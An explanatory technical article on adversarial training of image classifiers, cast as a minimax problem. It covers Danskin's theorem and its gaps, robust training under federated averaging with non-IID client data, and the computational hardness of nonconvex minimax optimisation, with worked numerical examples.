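# Adversarially robust neural network training as a minimax problem, on one machine and across many clients

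## What are adversarial training and federated learning?

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model to keep small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs from causing mistakes. It replaces each training example with a slightly altered copy that the model handles badly, then fits the model to that copy. The method grew out of concern about security. Federated learning trains one model on data that many owners hold, such as the photographs on people's phones, without gathering the data in one place. It grew out of concern about privacy and the difficulty of moving data.

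### Loss and stochastic gradient descent

A classifier takes an input *a*, such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Its output depends on its parameters θ, of which a neural network may have millions. The correct class is the label *b*, and a loss function ℓ(θ; a, b) measures the mismatch between output and label. The common choice for classification is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training examples small.

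The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ ℓ

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample of examples, called a mini-batch. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

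The same computation can differentiate the loss with respect to the input *a*, with θ held fixed. That gradient shows how to change each pixel of the picture to increase the loss, which is what an attacker wants to know.

### An adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moved each pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of its gradient's sign. This step matches the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The loss on the correct label rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.

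An adversarial example is an input *a* + δ that the model gets wrong, where *a* is an ordinary input and δ is a small perturbation that an attacker chose.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a small change to the input can have a large effect on the output. The model's score is the weighted sum w·a of the *d* input values. If an attacker may change each value by at most *r*, the score rises most when every value changes by exactly *r* in the direction of its weight's sign, and falls most when every value changes by *r* in the opposite direction. Either way, the score moves by *r* times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows in proportion to *d*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of *d*. For an image with 150,000 values, the attacker's perturbation is therefore several hundred times as effective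 as a random one. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear around a given input for small changes to add up in the same way. This remains a hypothesis about deep networks, though the calculation for linear models is exact.

### Which perturbations count as small

A claim of robustness means little until someone states which perturbations the attacker may use. The usual answer is a ball of radius *r* around the input, and two kinds of ball are common:

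- The ℓ∞ ball contains every δ whose largest entry is at most *r* in absolute value. No pixel value may change by more than *r*, but all of them may change at once.
- The ℓ2 ball contains every δ whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most *r*. The attacker has a total budget, and may spend it on a few pixels or spread it over many.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, researchers mostly use r = 8/255 for the ℓ∞ ball and r = 0.5 for the ℓ2 ball, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Neither ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each of them by 8/255 gives a δ of Euclidean length 1.74, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. Adding 0.5 to a single value gives a δ that is within the ℓ2 ball but about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

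Both balls are imperfect stand-ins for "looks the same to a person". In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out that small rotations and shifts of an image fall outside both balls, although these are also natural changes that an attacker could make.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated ball and radius. A weak attack may miss a damaging δ, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation in the ball. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of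 RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard.

Clean accuracy is almost no guide to robust accuracy. In *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and measured 88% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached 75% clean and 42% robust accuracy. Adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy in this way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list and found averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. On average, their clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training. The most robust model on the list had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifiers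 exceed 99% clean accuracy.

### Why training on perturbed inputs became the usual defence

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered data, so there was little reason to expect the resulting network to withstand an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues responded by including attacked inputs in training. On handwritten digits, their one-step attack had raised a network's error rate to 89.4%, while a network trained on such inputs got 17.9% of them wrong. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. Other defences looked better at first but later failed. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built new attacks that succeeded every time. After many such failures, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017),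 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed first fixing a ball of allowed changes around each input, then minimising the loss at the worst point in it, which makes training a minimax problem. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, which is modest by the standards of today's leaderboard, but they had stated clearly what the network was supposed to resist. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, still describe adversarial training as the only approach that has stayed effective, and list randomised layers, detectors and input filters among those that stronger attacks have defeated.

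### One round of federated averaging

All of this assumes that the training data sit in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, dropped that assumption and introduced both the name "federated learning" and its basic algorithm, federated averaging. There are *n* clients, each with its own data, and a server that coordinates them. If f_i(θ) is the average loss on client *i*'s data, the aim is to minimise

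f(θ) = p_1 f_1(θ) + … + p_n f_n(θ)

where the weight p_i is client *i*'s share of all the training examples. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks *P* of the *n* clients at random and sends them the current parameters θ.
2. Each chosen client starts from θ and takes τ_i steps of SGD on its own data, which gives it a local model θ_i.
3. The client sends θ_i back to the server. Its data stay where they are.
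4. The server averages the local models, giving more weight to clients with more examples. The average is the θ with which the next round begins.

If every client participates and takes one step with its full local gradient, the average of the results is θ − η(p_1 ∇f_1(θ) + … + p_n ∇f_n(θ)), which is one ordinary gradient step on *f*. With more local steps this equality no longer holds, because after the first step the clients compute their gradients at different points. The local models then start to move apart, each towards its own client's optimum (client drift).

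Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a usable network if they started from the same parameters, and in federated averaging all clients start each round from the same θ. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images each. The average had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either network when both had started from the same random parameters, but it performed badly when they had started from different ones. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and found that averaging lowered the loss on both clean and attacked images.

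### Why clients work between exchanges

In a data centre, machines exchange results quickly, and computation is the main bottleneck. Among phones, the bottleneck is communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less, and to take part in only a few rounds a day, while charging on unmetered wi-fi. Each phone holds little data and has a fast processor, so extra computation adds very little time. Plain SGD with one step per exchange is poorly suited to these conditions. McMahan and colleagues cite an earlier digit classifier that needed 50,000 steps, which would mean 50,000 rounds. Taking several local steps per round uses more computation to make more progress between exchanges.

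This design adds three complications. Most directly, the clients' models drift apart because each client takes several local steps. Clients also do unequal amounts of work. In federated averaging, each client makes a set number of passes over its own data, so with 20 passes and mini-batches of 50, a client with 600 examples takes 240 steps while a client with 100 takes 40. Finally, the server receives updates from only *P* of the *n* clients in each round. McMahan and colleagues draw those clients at random, but they note that real availability may depend on the data, because speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different times.

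### How client data differ, and how experiments imitate it

All three complications do more harm because the clients' data are not random samples of the same data. One person photographs children and another photographs food, and some people take a hundred times as many pictures as others. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning that the examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

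Public datasets seldom come divided by user, so experimenters usually divide them artificially. They often use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, gave 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each and drew each client's mix of classes from Dir(α**p**), where **p** is the class mix of the whole dataset and the experimenter chooses α. Each client's mix approaches **p** as α grows, and a single class as α shrinks towards zero. With ten equally common classes, a class makes up 10% of a client's data on average, and the standard deviation of that share is 3 percentage points at α = 100 and 21 points at α = 1. In their most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% clean accuracy, against 86.0% for training on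 pooled data.

Values of α cannot always be compared directly across papers, because the convention varies. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full concentration α, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes. With ten classes, its "severe" setting of α = 0.5 corresponds to α = 5 in the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, a much milder split than their own 0.5. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) reverses the procedure and divides the examples of each class among the clients, with α as low as 0.001. Clients then differ in how much data they hold as well as in which classes, so they also do unequal amounts of local work. Some experiments do not use the Dirichlet distribution. Shah and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients so that each held 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of every other class.

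### Perturbed inputs and malicious clients

In federated learning, "adversary" can also mean someone who controls some of the clients during training and sends the server false updates, and "robust" can mean able to withstand such updates. Plain averaging offers no protection, because one of *P* equally weighted clients that knew the other local models could choose its own to make the average equal any θ. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al., 2019) describes the usual countermeasure, which is to replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as a median. It also reports that later attacks got past several defences of this type.

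*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion, in which an attacker perturbs inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with training. A defence against one need not help with the other. A server that takes medians of honest updates from ordinary training can still produce a network with 0% robust accuracy, and adversarial training by honest clients does not stop a dishonest client from sending arbitrary updates. Shah and colleagues, like most who combine adversarial training with federated averaging, address only evasion. They assume that the server is trusted, that clients follow the procedure, and that the attacker perturbs images only after training is over.

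## How is robust training written as a minimax problem?

The formulation of Mądry and colleagues fits on one line. Examples (a, b) come from some distribution, and the attacker may add any perturbation δ from a set S, usually an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball of radius *r*. The goal is the θ that solves

min_θ Φ(θ), where Φ(θ) = E[ max_δ ℓ(θ; a + δ, b) ]

Here E is the average over the distribution of examples, and the maximum runs over all δ in S. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most while the network is fixed. The outer minimisation trains the network as usual, but it lowers the worst-case loss Φ(θ), the value function, instead of the clean loss.

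On a training set of N examples, a plain average replaces E, and each example *j* has its own perturbation δ_j:

Φ(θ) = (1/N) [ max ℓ(θ; a_1 + δ_1, b_1) + … + max ℓ(θ; a_N + δ_N, b_N) ]

Each δ_j appears in only one term, so maximising the terms separately gives the same value as stacking the δ_j into one long variable δ and maximising the whole average over δ. The problem then has the standard form min_θ max_δ f(θ, δ). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so its δ has about 154 million entries.

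Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of preparing for the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. The same idea was later applied in robust optimisation to problems whose data are known only to lie within some set. The minimax formulation gave research on adversarial examples a common account of attacks and defences. For instance, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues solves the inner problem exactly if a linear approximation replaces the loss, so training on its outputs is a rough way of solving the minimax problem.

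A low value of Φ also gives a guarantee. If the worst-case cross-entropy at an example is below ln 2, about 0.693, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half for every δ in S, so no allowed attack, known or not yet invented, can change the answer. The guarantee depends on knowing the true maximum, which an attack may fail to find.

### Why the maximum sits inside the expectation

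The position of the maximum determines what the attacker knows when choosing δ. If the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker sees each photograph before choosing a change for it. If it is outside, as in max_δ E[ℓ(θ; a + δ, b)], the attacker must choose one δ to add to every photograph. The loss with the maximum outside is never larger than the loss with it inside, because an attacker who chooses separately for each photograph can choose the same δ every time.

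The attacker also knows θ, so the maximum comes after the minimum. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. This description suits a deployed classifier, whose parameters are fixed before anyone attacks it.

### Whether both sides should use the same loss

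An attacker wants the network to give a wrong answer, but maximising cross-entropy can favour a perturbation that doesn't cause one. Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 to three classes under one perturbation, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 under another, where the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 1.05 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so maximising it selects the first perturbation, even though the network still classifies that input correctly and only the second perturbation causes a misclassification.

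Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) challenge the usual formulation on this ground in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Cevher's lecture of the same title explains the problem with a bound. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the error count (0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one), so pushing it down limits the errors, but pushing it up need not cause one. They therefore have the trainer still minimise cross-entropy, while the attacker maximises the gap between the score of the best wrong class and that of the correct class. With only two classes, maximising this gap is equivalent to maximising cross-entropy, so the objection does not apply to the example below. The rest of this account keeps cross-entropy for both sides because its minimax theory requires a single loss.

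### A linear classifier worked by hand

Let the label *b* be +1 or −1, and let a linear classifier compute the score θ·a. The margin m = b(θ·a) is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy. As an example, take θ = (2, −1), a = (1, 0.5), b = 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius r = 0.25.

Without an attack, the margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. A perturbation changes the margin by 2δ_1 − δ_2. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the worst perturbation moves each input value by the full *r* in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.25, 0.25). The attacked input is (0.75, 0.75), the margin falls to 0.75 and the loss rises to 0.387. The classifier is still correct, and would remain so until *r* reached 0.5.

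In general the worst margin is m − r‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and so

max_δ ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m + r‖θ‖₁))

The maximum has disappeared, leaving an ordinary minimisation over θ. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies gradient descent on this expression, summed over a dataset with a separate δ_j for each example. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to show that a different ball changes only the norm. For an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, the margin falls by *r* times the Euclidean length of θ, which here is 0.559, and the loss rises only to 0.329. The result does not depend on the logistic loss either. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) restates a theorem that any loss that is convex in a linear model's prediction is largest when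 the prediction moves as far as it can either up or down, so the inner problem can be solved by comparing the loss at those two extremes.

This problem is easy, but it violates classical minimax theory's assumption that the loss is concave in the maximised variable. As δ moves in a straight line from (0.25, −0.25) through zero to (−0.25, 0.25), the margin falls evenly from 2.25 to 1.5 to 0.75. The loss rises by 0.101 over the first half of the line, from 0.100 to 0.201, and by 0.186 over the second half, to 0.387. The loss is convex in δ, and strictly so along this line, so the inner problem is not concave even for a linear model. Its maximum lies at a corner of the ball, where the gradient with respect to δ is not zero.

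With a linear model, the loss always rises as the margin falls, so the attacker can maximise the loss by minimising the margin, which is linear in δ. A deep network's loss is in general neither convex nor concave in δ, so practitioners search for a δ that gives a high loss by taking repeated gradient steps inside the ball.

### Danskin's theorem

Suppose that the attacker has found the worst δ for the current θ, and we now need to decide how to change θ. This is difficult because Φ contains a maximum, and the worst δ changes when θ does. The usual tool is a theorem that John Danskin set out in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (Danskin, 1967).

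The theorem has three conditions. The set S must be compact, which for the balls used here means closed and bounded. The function f(θ, δ) must be continuous, and differentiable in θ for every δ in S. Its gradient ∇_θ f(θ, δ) must vary continuously with both θ and δ. Let S⋆(θ) be the set of all δ in S that attain the maximum at θ. Then Φ has a slope in every direction *h*, and that slope is

Φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h·∇_θ f(θ, δ) over all δ in S⋆(θ)

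If S⋆(θ) contains a single point δ⋆, then Φ is differentiable at θ and

∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ⋆)

By this theorem, we can hold the worst perturbation fixed when differentiating with respect to θ. The theorem does not require *f* to be concave in δ, so it covers the linear example.

To see why the result is plausible, fix the δ⋆ that is worst at the current parameters θ. Because Φ takes the maximum over all perturbations, it is at least as large as *f* with this δ⋆ at any parameters, and the two are equal at the current θ. Φ minus *f* therefore has its minimum, zero, at the current θ. If Φ is differentiable there, the gradient of the difference must be zero, so the two gradients agree.

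The linear example confirms this, since the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the attacked input (0.75, 0.75) is (−0.241, −0.241), and differentiating the closed formula with the term r‖θ‖₁ gives the same vector. A descent step with η = 1 moves θ to (2.241, −0.759) and reduces the worst-case loss from 0.387 to 0.285.

This justifies adversarial training as it is done in practice, which is to find the worst perturbation of each example, treat the perturbed examples as ordinary data, and take a gradient step on θ. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gives the result for a whole training set, where the gradient of the sum of maxima is the sum of the gradients, each taken at that example's worst δ.

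### Where the justification has gaps

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that the negative gradient at *any* maximiser, if it is not zero, is a direction in which Φ decreases, even if the maximiser is not unique. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Let θ be a single number, let δ range over [−1, 1], and let f(θ, δ) = θδ. Then Φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but a step of any length in the direction −1 raises Φ.

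The original proof shows that Φ rises along the gradient and concludes that Φ must fall in the opposite direction. That conclusion holds for a smooth function but not at a kink, where a function can rise in both directions.

In the counterexample θ = 0 is already the minimum, but the same problem can occur at a point that is not a minimum. With a second parameter, let f(θ, δ) = 2θ_1δ + θ_2, so that Φ(θ) = 2|θ_1| + θ_2. At θ = (0, 0), choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient (2, 1), and a step of size η against it raises Φ by 3η, whereas lowering θ_2 alone by η would reduce Φ by η. A descent direction has to lower the loss at all the tied worst perturbations.

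Under the theorem's conditions Φ is differentiable at almost every θ, so exact ties that produce a kink are rare. But training takes steps of finite length, so near-ties can cause the same problem. At θ = (0.001, 0) in the last example, δ = 1 is the only maximiser and the gradient is correct, yet a step with η = 0.1 raises Φ from 0.002 to 0.298. Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher reports that attacks on the same input from different starting points end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern, with angles close to 90° between the perturbations.

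The false corollary leaves a gap in the argument for standard adversarial training. Latorre and colleagues used the theorem's full formula to construct a different update, Danskin's Descent Direction. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But standard adversarial training still worked better for networks with the usual components, ReLU units and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

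Ordinary networks also break the theorem's smoothness condition. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless, since training should almost never land exactly on a point where the slope jumps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks in θ by replacing the gradient with a set of generalised gradients. That version still requires at least one exact maximiser.

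Nobody can compute exact maximisers for a deep network, and a poor substitute can be useless. Suppose a linear classifier with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), has a clean margin of 1.2 and a worst-case margin of 0.8. The worst-case loss is 0.2, but an attack that returns δ = 0 finds zero loss and a zero gradient, so training stops. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so a descent step there at least reduces the worst-case loss over that set. They also observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They measured this loss only on the perturbations their attack found, so Φ itself could be higher.

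### Three kinds of adversary in federated training

With data on *n* clients, the natural starting point is the weighted objective of federated averaging with a second variable added. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023), in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, write it as

min_θ max_δ F(θ, δ), where F(θ, δ) = p_1 f_1(θ, δ) + … + p_n f_n(θ, δ)

The formula leaves open what δ stands for, and there are three possibilities:

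- A perturbation for each example. Every image on every client has its own δ_j, as Mądry and colleagues intended. If p_i is the client's share of the examples, the objective is identical to theirs on the pooled data.
- An adversary variable for each client. Client *i* has its own δ_i, and the objective becomes the weighted sum of max f_i(θ, δ_i) over the clients. In the simplest case, client *i* adds the same δ_i to all of its images.
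- One perturbation shared by all data. A single δ, the size of one image, is added to every image on every client.

In the per-client version, Yashwanth and colleagues allow δ_i to have a different dimension on each client, so it may be a stack of separate perturbations, one for each of client *i*'s images. The per-client version is then the same as the per-example version. The comparison below uses the simplest case, with one image-sized δ_i for each client.

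For any θ, the worst-case loss is lowest with one shared perturbation, at least as high with one per client, and at least as high as that with one per example, because an attacker who can choose separate perturbations can also make them all equal. To show how large the gaps can be, we keep θ = (2, −1) and r = 0.25 and add the mirror image of the earlier example, a = (−1, −0.5) with b = −1. Both examples have a margin of 1.5, so the average clean loss is 0.201.

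With separate perturbations, the attacker lowers both margins to 0.75 and the average loss is 0.387. A shared δ cannot lower both, because the labels are opposite and whatever it subtracts from one margin it adds to the other. The attacker's best choice makes the margins 0.75 and 2.25, with losses of 0.387 and 0.100, and the average is 0.244. The two changes in loss cancel to first order, so the small rise in the average comes only from the curvature of the loss. Two values of δ attain this maximum, (−0.25, 0.25) and its negative. They happen to give the same gradient with respect to θ, so Φ is differentiable here despite the tie.

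The per-client value depends on how the data are divided. If one client holds the first example and another holds its mirror image, each client's δ_i perturbs only one example, and the loss is 0.387. If both clients hold a copy of both examples, the same cancellation as before occurs on each client, and the loss is 0.244.

| Adversary | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.201 |
| One perturbation shared by all data | 0.244 |
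| One for each client, both labels on each client | 0.244 |
| One for each client, one label on each client | 0.387 |
| One for each example | 0.387 |

When δ_i is the size of one image, more skewed data can make the adversary stronger at the same radius, so two experiments that split the data differently may not pose equally hard problems.

Research on image classifiers drew the same distinction before it mattered to federated learning. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, contrasts adversarial risk, where the perturbation depends on the sample, with universal adversarial risk, where one perturbation serves the whole data distribution. The universal risk never exceeds the adversarial risk. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) concludes that ordinary adversarial training minimises a loose upper bound on the universal risk.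 It finds that this training protects strongly against universal perturbations but considerably reduces performance on clean images. Shared adversarial training tightens the bound by dividing each mini-batch into groups of images that share a perturbation. A network with a low loss under the worst shared δ may still have a high loss under separate perturbations.

This affects how to interpret the experiments in federated minimax papers, which often use the shared version and call it robust training. For example, Sharma and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images divided among 15 clients. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the problem, but their formula has one δ, of Euclidean length at most 1, outside the sum over all the images. This fits the theory they were testing, in which δ is a single vector that clients update locally and the server combines, just as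 it combines θ. Yashwanth and colleagues point out that perturbations of individual images do not fit that scheme, because clients with different numbers of images have adversary variables of different sizes, which the server cannot meaningfully average.

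## When can such a minimax problem be solved at all?

Finding the θ with the lowest possible loss is NP-hard in general, so researchers training an ordinary network with SGD settle for a point where the gradient is close to zero. With a maximisation inside the minimisation, it is less obvious what the corresponding goal should be, or whether any algorithm can reach it.

### Nash points and Stackelberg points

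Even an exact solution has two possible definitions. A pair (θ⋆, δ⋆) is a Nash point if neither side gains by moving alone:

f(θ⋆, δ) ≤ f(θ⋆, δ⋆) ≤ f(θ, δ⋆) for every allowed θ and δ

A pair (θ⋆, δ⋆) is a Stackelberg point if δ⋆ maximises f(θ⋆, ·) and θ⋆ minimises the value function Φ. Under this definition, the trainer expects the attacker to respond to a change in θ, whereas under the Nash definition the trainer expects δ to stay fixed.

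If *f* is convex in θ and concave in δ, and both variables range over bounded closed convex sets, the order of moves does not affect the value and a Nash point exists. Without these conditions, a Nash point may not exist. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with both variables in [0, 1]. The trainer gains by moving θ towards δ and the attacker gains by moving δ away from θ, so at least one of them can always gain by moving. A Stackelberg point does exist at θ = 0.5, where Φ(θ), the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)², reaches its minimum of 0.25. The attacker can respond with either δ = 0 or δ = 1.

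The same example shows why the Stackelberg definition suits robust training. Suppose θ = 0.5 and δ = 0. By the Nash criterion, the trainer should move to θ = 0, where the loss against δ = 0 is zero. But the attacker would then switch to δ = 1, and the loss would be 1, four times the loss at θ = 0.5. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) makes this argument for adversarial training, and *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) extends it to most uses of minimax problems in machine learning. Stackelberg points also always exist when *f* is continuous and both sets are compact, although finding one is still NP-hard in general.

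Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version, the local minimax point. At such a point, δ⋆ is a local maximiser, and no small change in θ lowers the loss once the attacker has responded with a small change in δ. The largest response allowed must shrink to zero as the change in θ does. One of their examples is f(θ, δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ² at the origin. With δ fixed at zero, the trainer can lower the loss by moving θ in either direction, so the origin is not a local Nash point. But the attacker can respond with δ = 2.5θ, which raises the loss to 5.25θ², so the origin is a local minimax point.

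For several years no gradient-based method was known to converge only to such points. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, November 2026) partly solves this problem with a method that combines gradient steps with random trials of nearby δ. The method converges with probability one to a local minimax point at which the attacker's response is at most proportional to the trainer's move. The proof assumes that at least one such point exists and that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible wherever the gradient of *f* vanishes. If early attempts fail, the method restarts from points sampled throughout the space, so the theorem guarantees eventual convergence, but not within a practical number of steps.

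### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

Someone who trains a robust classifier wants a good θ and does not need δ afterwards. In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) therefore measure progress by Φ alone. If Φ is differentiable, θ is an ε-stationary point when ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε.

The difficulty is that Φ can have a kink where two perturbations tie for worst. In the example with (θ − δ)², when θ is just below 0.5, the worst δ is 1 and the slope of Φ is about −1. When θ is just above 0.5, the worst δ is 0 and the slope is about +1. An algorithm that stops at θ = 0.5001 has almost reached the minimum at 0.5, but the slope at 0.5001 is still 1.0002.

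Lin and colleagues deal with this by smoothing Φ. Suppose that *f* is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most *L* times the distance moved. Then Φ is weakly convex: adding (L/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. Its Moreau envelope is

Φ̂(θ) = min over w of [ Φ(w) + L‖w − θ‖² ]

The envelope is differentiable, and its gradient is 2L(θ − w⋆), where w⋆ is the minimising *w*. When Φ has kinks, θ counts as ε-stationary if this gradient has length at most ε. Then θ is within ε/(2L) of w⋆, where Φ is nearly flat in the sense that at least one of its generalised gradients has length at most ε.

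The earlier counterexample to the false corollary of Danskin's theorem, f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ in [−1, 1], has Φ(θ) = |θ| and L = 1. The envelope is θ² when |θ| ≤ 0.5 and |θ| − 0.25 otherwise. At θ = 0.01 the envelope's gradient is 0.02, although Φ has slope 1 there. The point is therefore ε-stationary with ε = 0.02, and the minimum at θ = 0 is 0.01 away, which is exactly ε/(2L).

None of this requires *f* to be concave in δ, but computing Φ at even one θ means solving the attacker's problem completely. Much of the theory for the general case therefore uses a weaker target that depends only on the gradients of *f*. Call (θ, δ) a stationary pair if no allowed change to either variable alone promises a first-order improvement of more than ε:

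−∇_θ f · (θ′ − θ) ≤ ε and ∇_δ f · (δ′ − δ) ≤ ε for every allowed θ′ and δ′

Stationary pairs always exist for smooth *f* on compact convex sets. If *f* is concave in δ, the loss at a stationary pair is within ε of the worst loss for that θ. Otherwise it may be far below the worst. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a small regression problem in which an adversary may choose any label *u* between −5 and 5. The loss is ½(θ − u)² plus a term in θ alone. At θ = 0 and u = 0, the loss and both its derivatives are zero, but changing the label to 5 would raise the loss to 12.5.

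### How hard the general problem is

Projected gradient descent, which returns to the allowed set after each step, can minimise a smooth function to the point where no short move lowers it by more than ε, using on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that minimax problems are much harder, at least if the constraints may link the two variables. Finding a pair from which neither side can gain more than ε by a short move is then PPAD-complete. PPAD is the class of search problems reducible to the following one. In a directed graph too large to write down, each node has at most one edge in and one out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. A second end must exist, but no known method is guaranteed to be much faster than following the path. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete, and decades of work have produced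 no polynomial-time algorithm.

They also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. An algorithm that learns about *f* only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε, the smoothness constant and the bound on the gradient.

They explain that minimisation differs because a minimiser's loss falls at every step, so the loss measures progress and the path can never return to an earlier point. In a minimax problem, the trainer's moves lower the loss and the attacker's raise it, so the same values can recur all along the path, which may close into a cycle.

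In their construction, however, the allowed δ depends on θ. Adversarial training has no such coupling, because the ball of radius *r* is the same for every network. The coupling is essential to their proof. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the same lower bound holds for coupled problems that are concave in δ, which become tractable once the constraints are separate. So the earlier result did not settle the uncoupled case, which is the one that matters for robust training and which stayed open until 2026.

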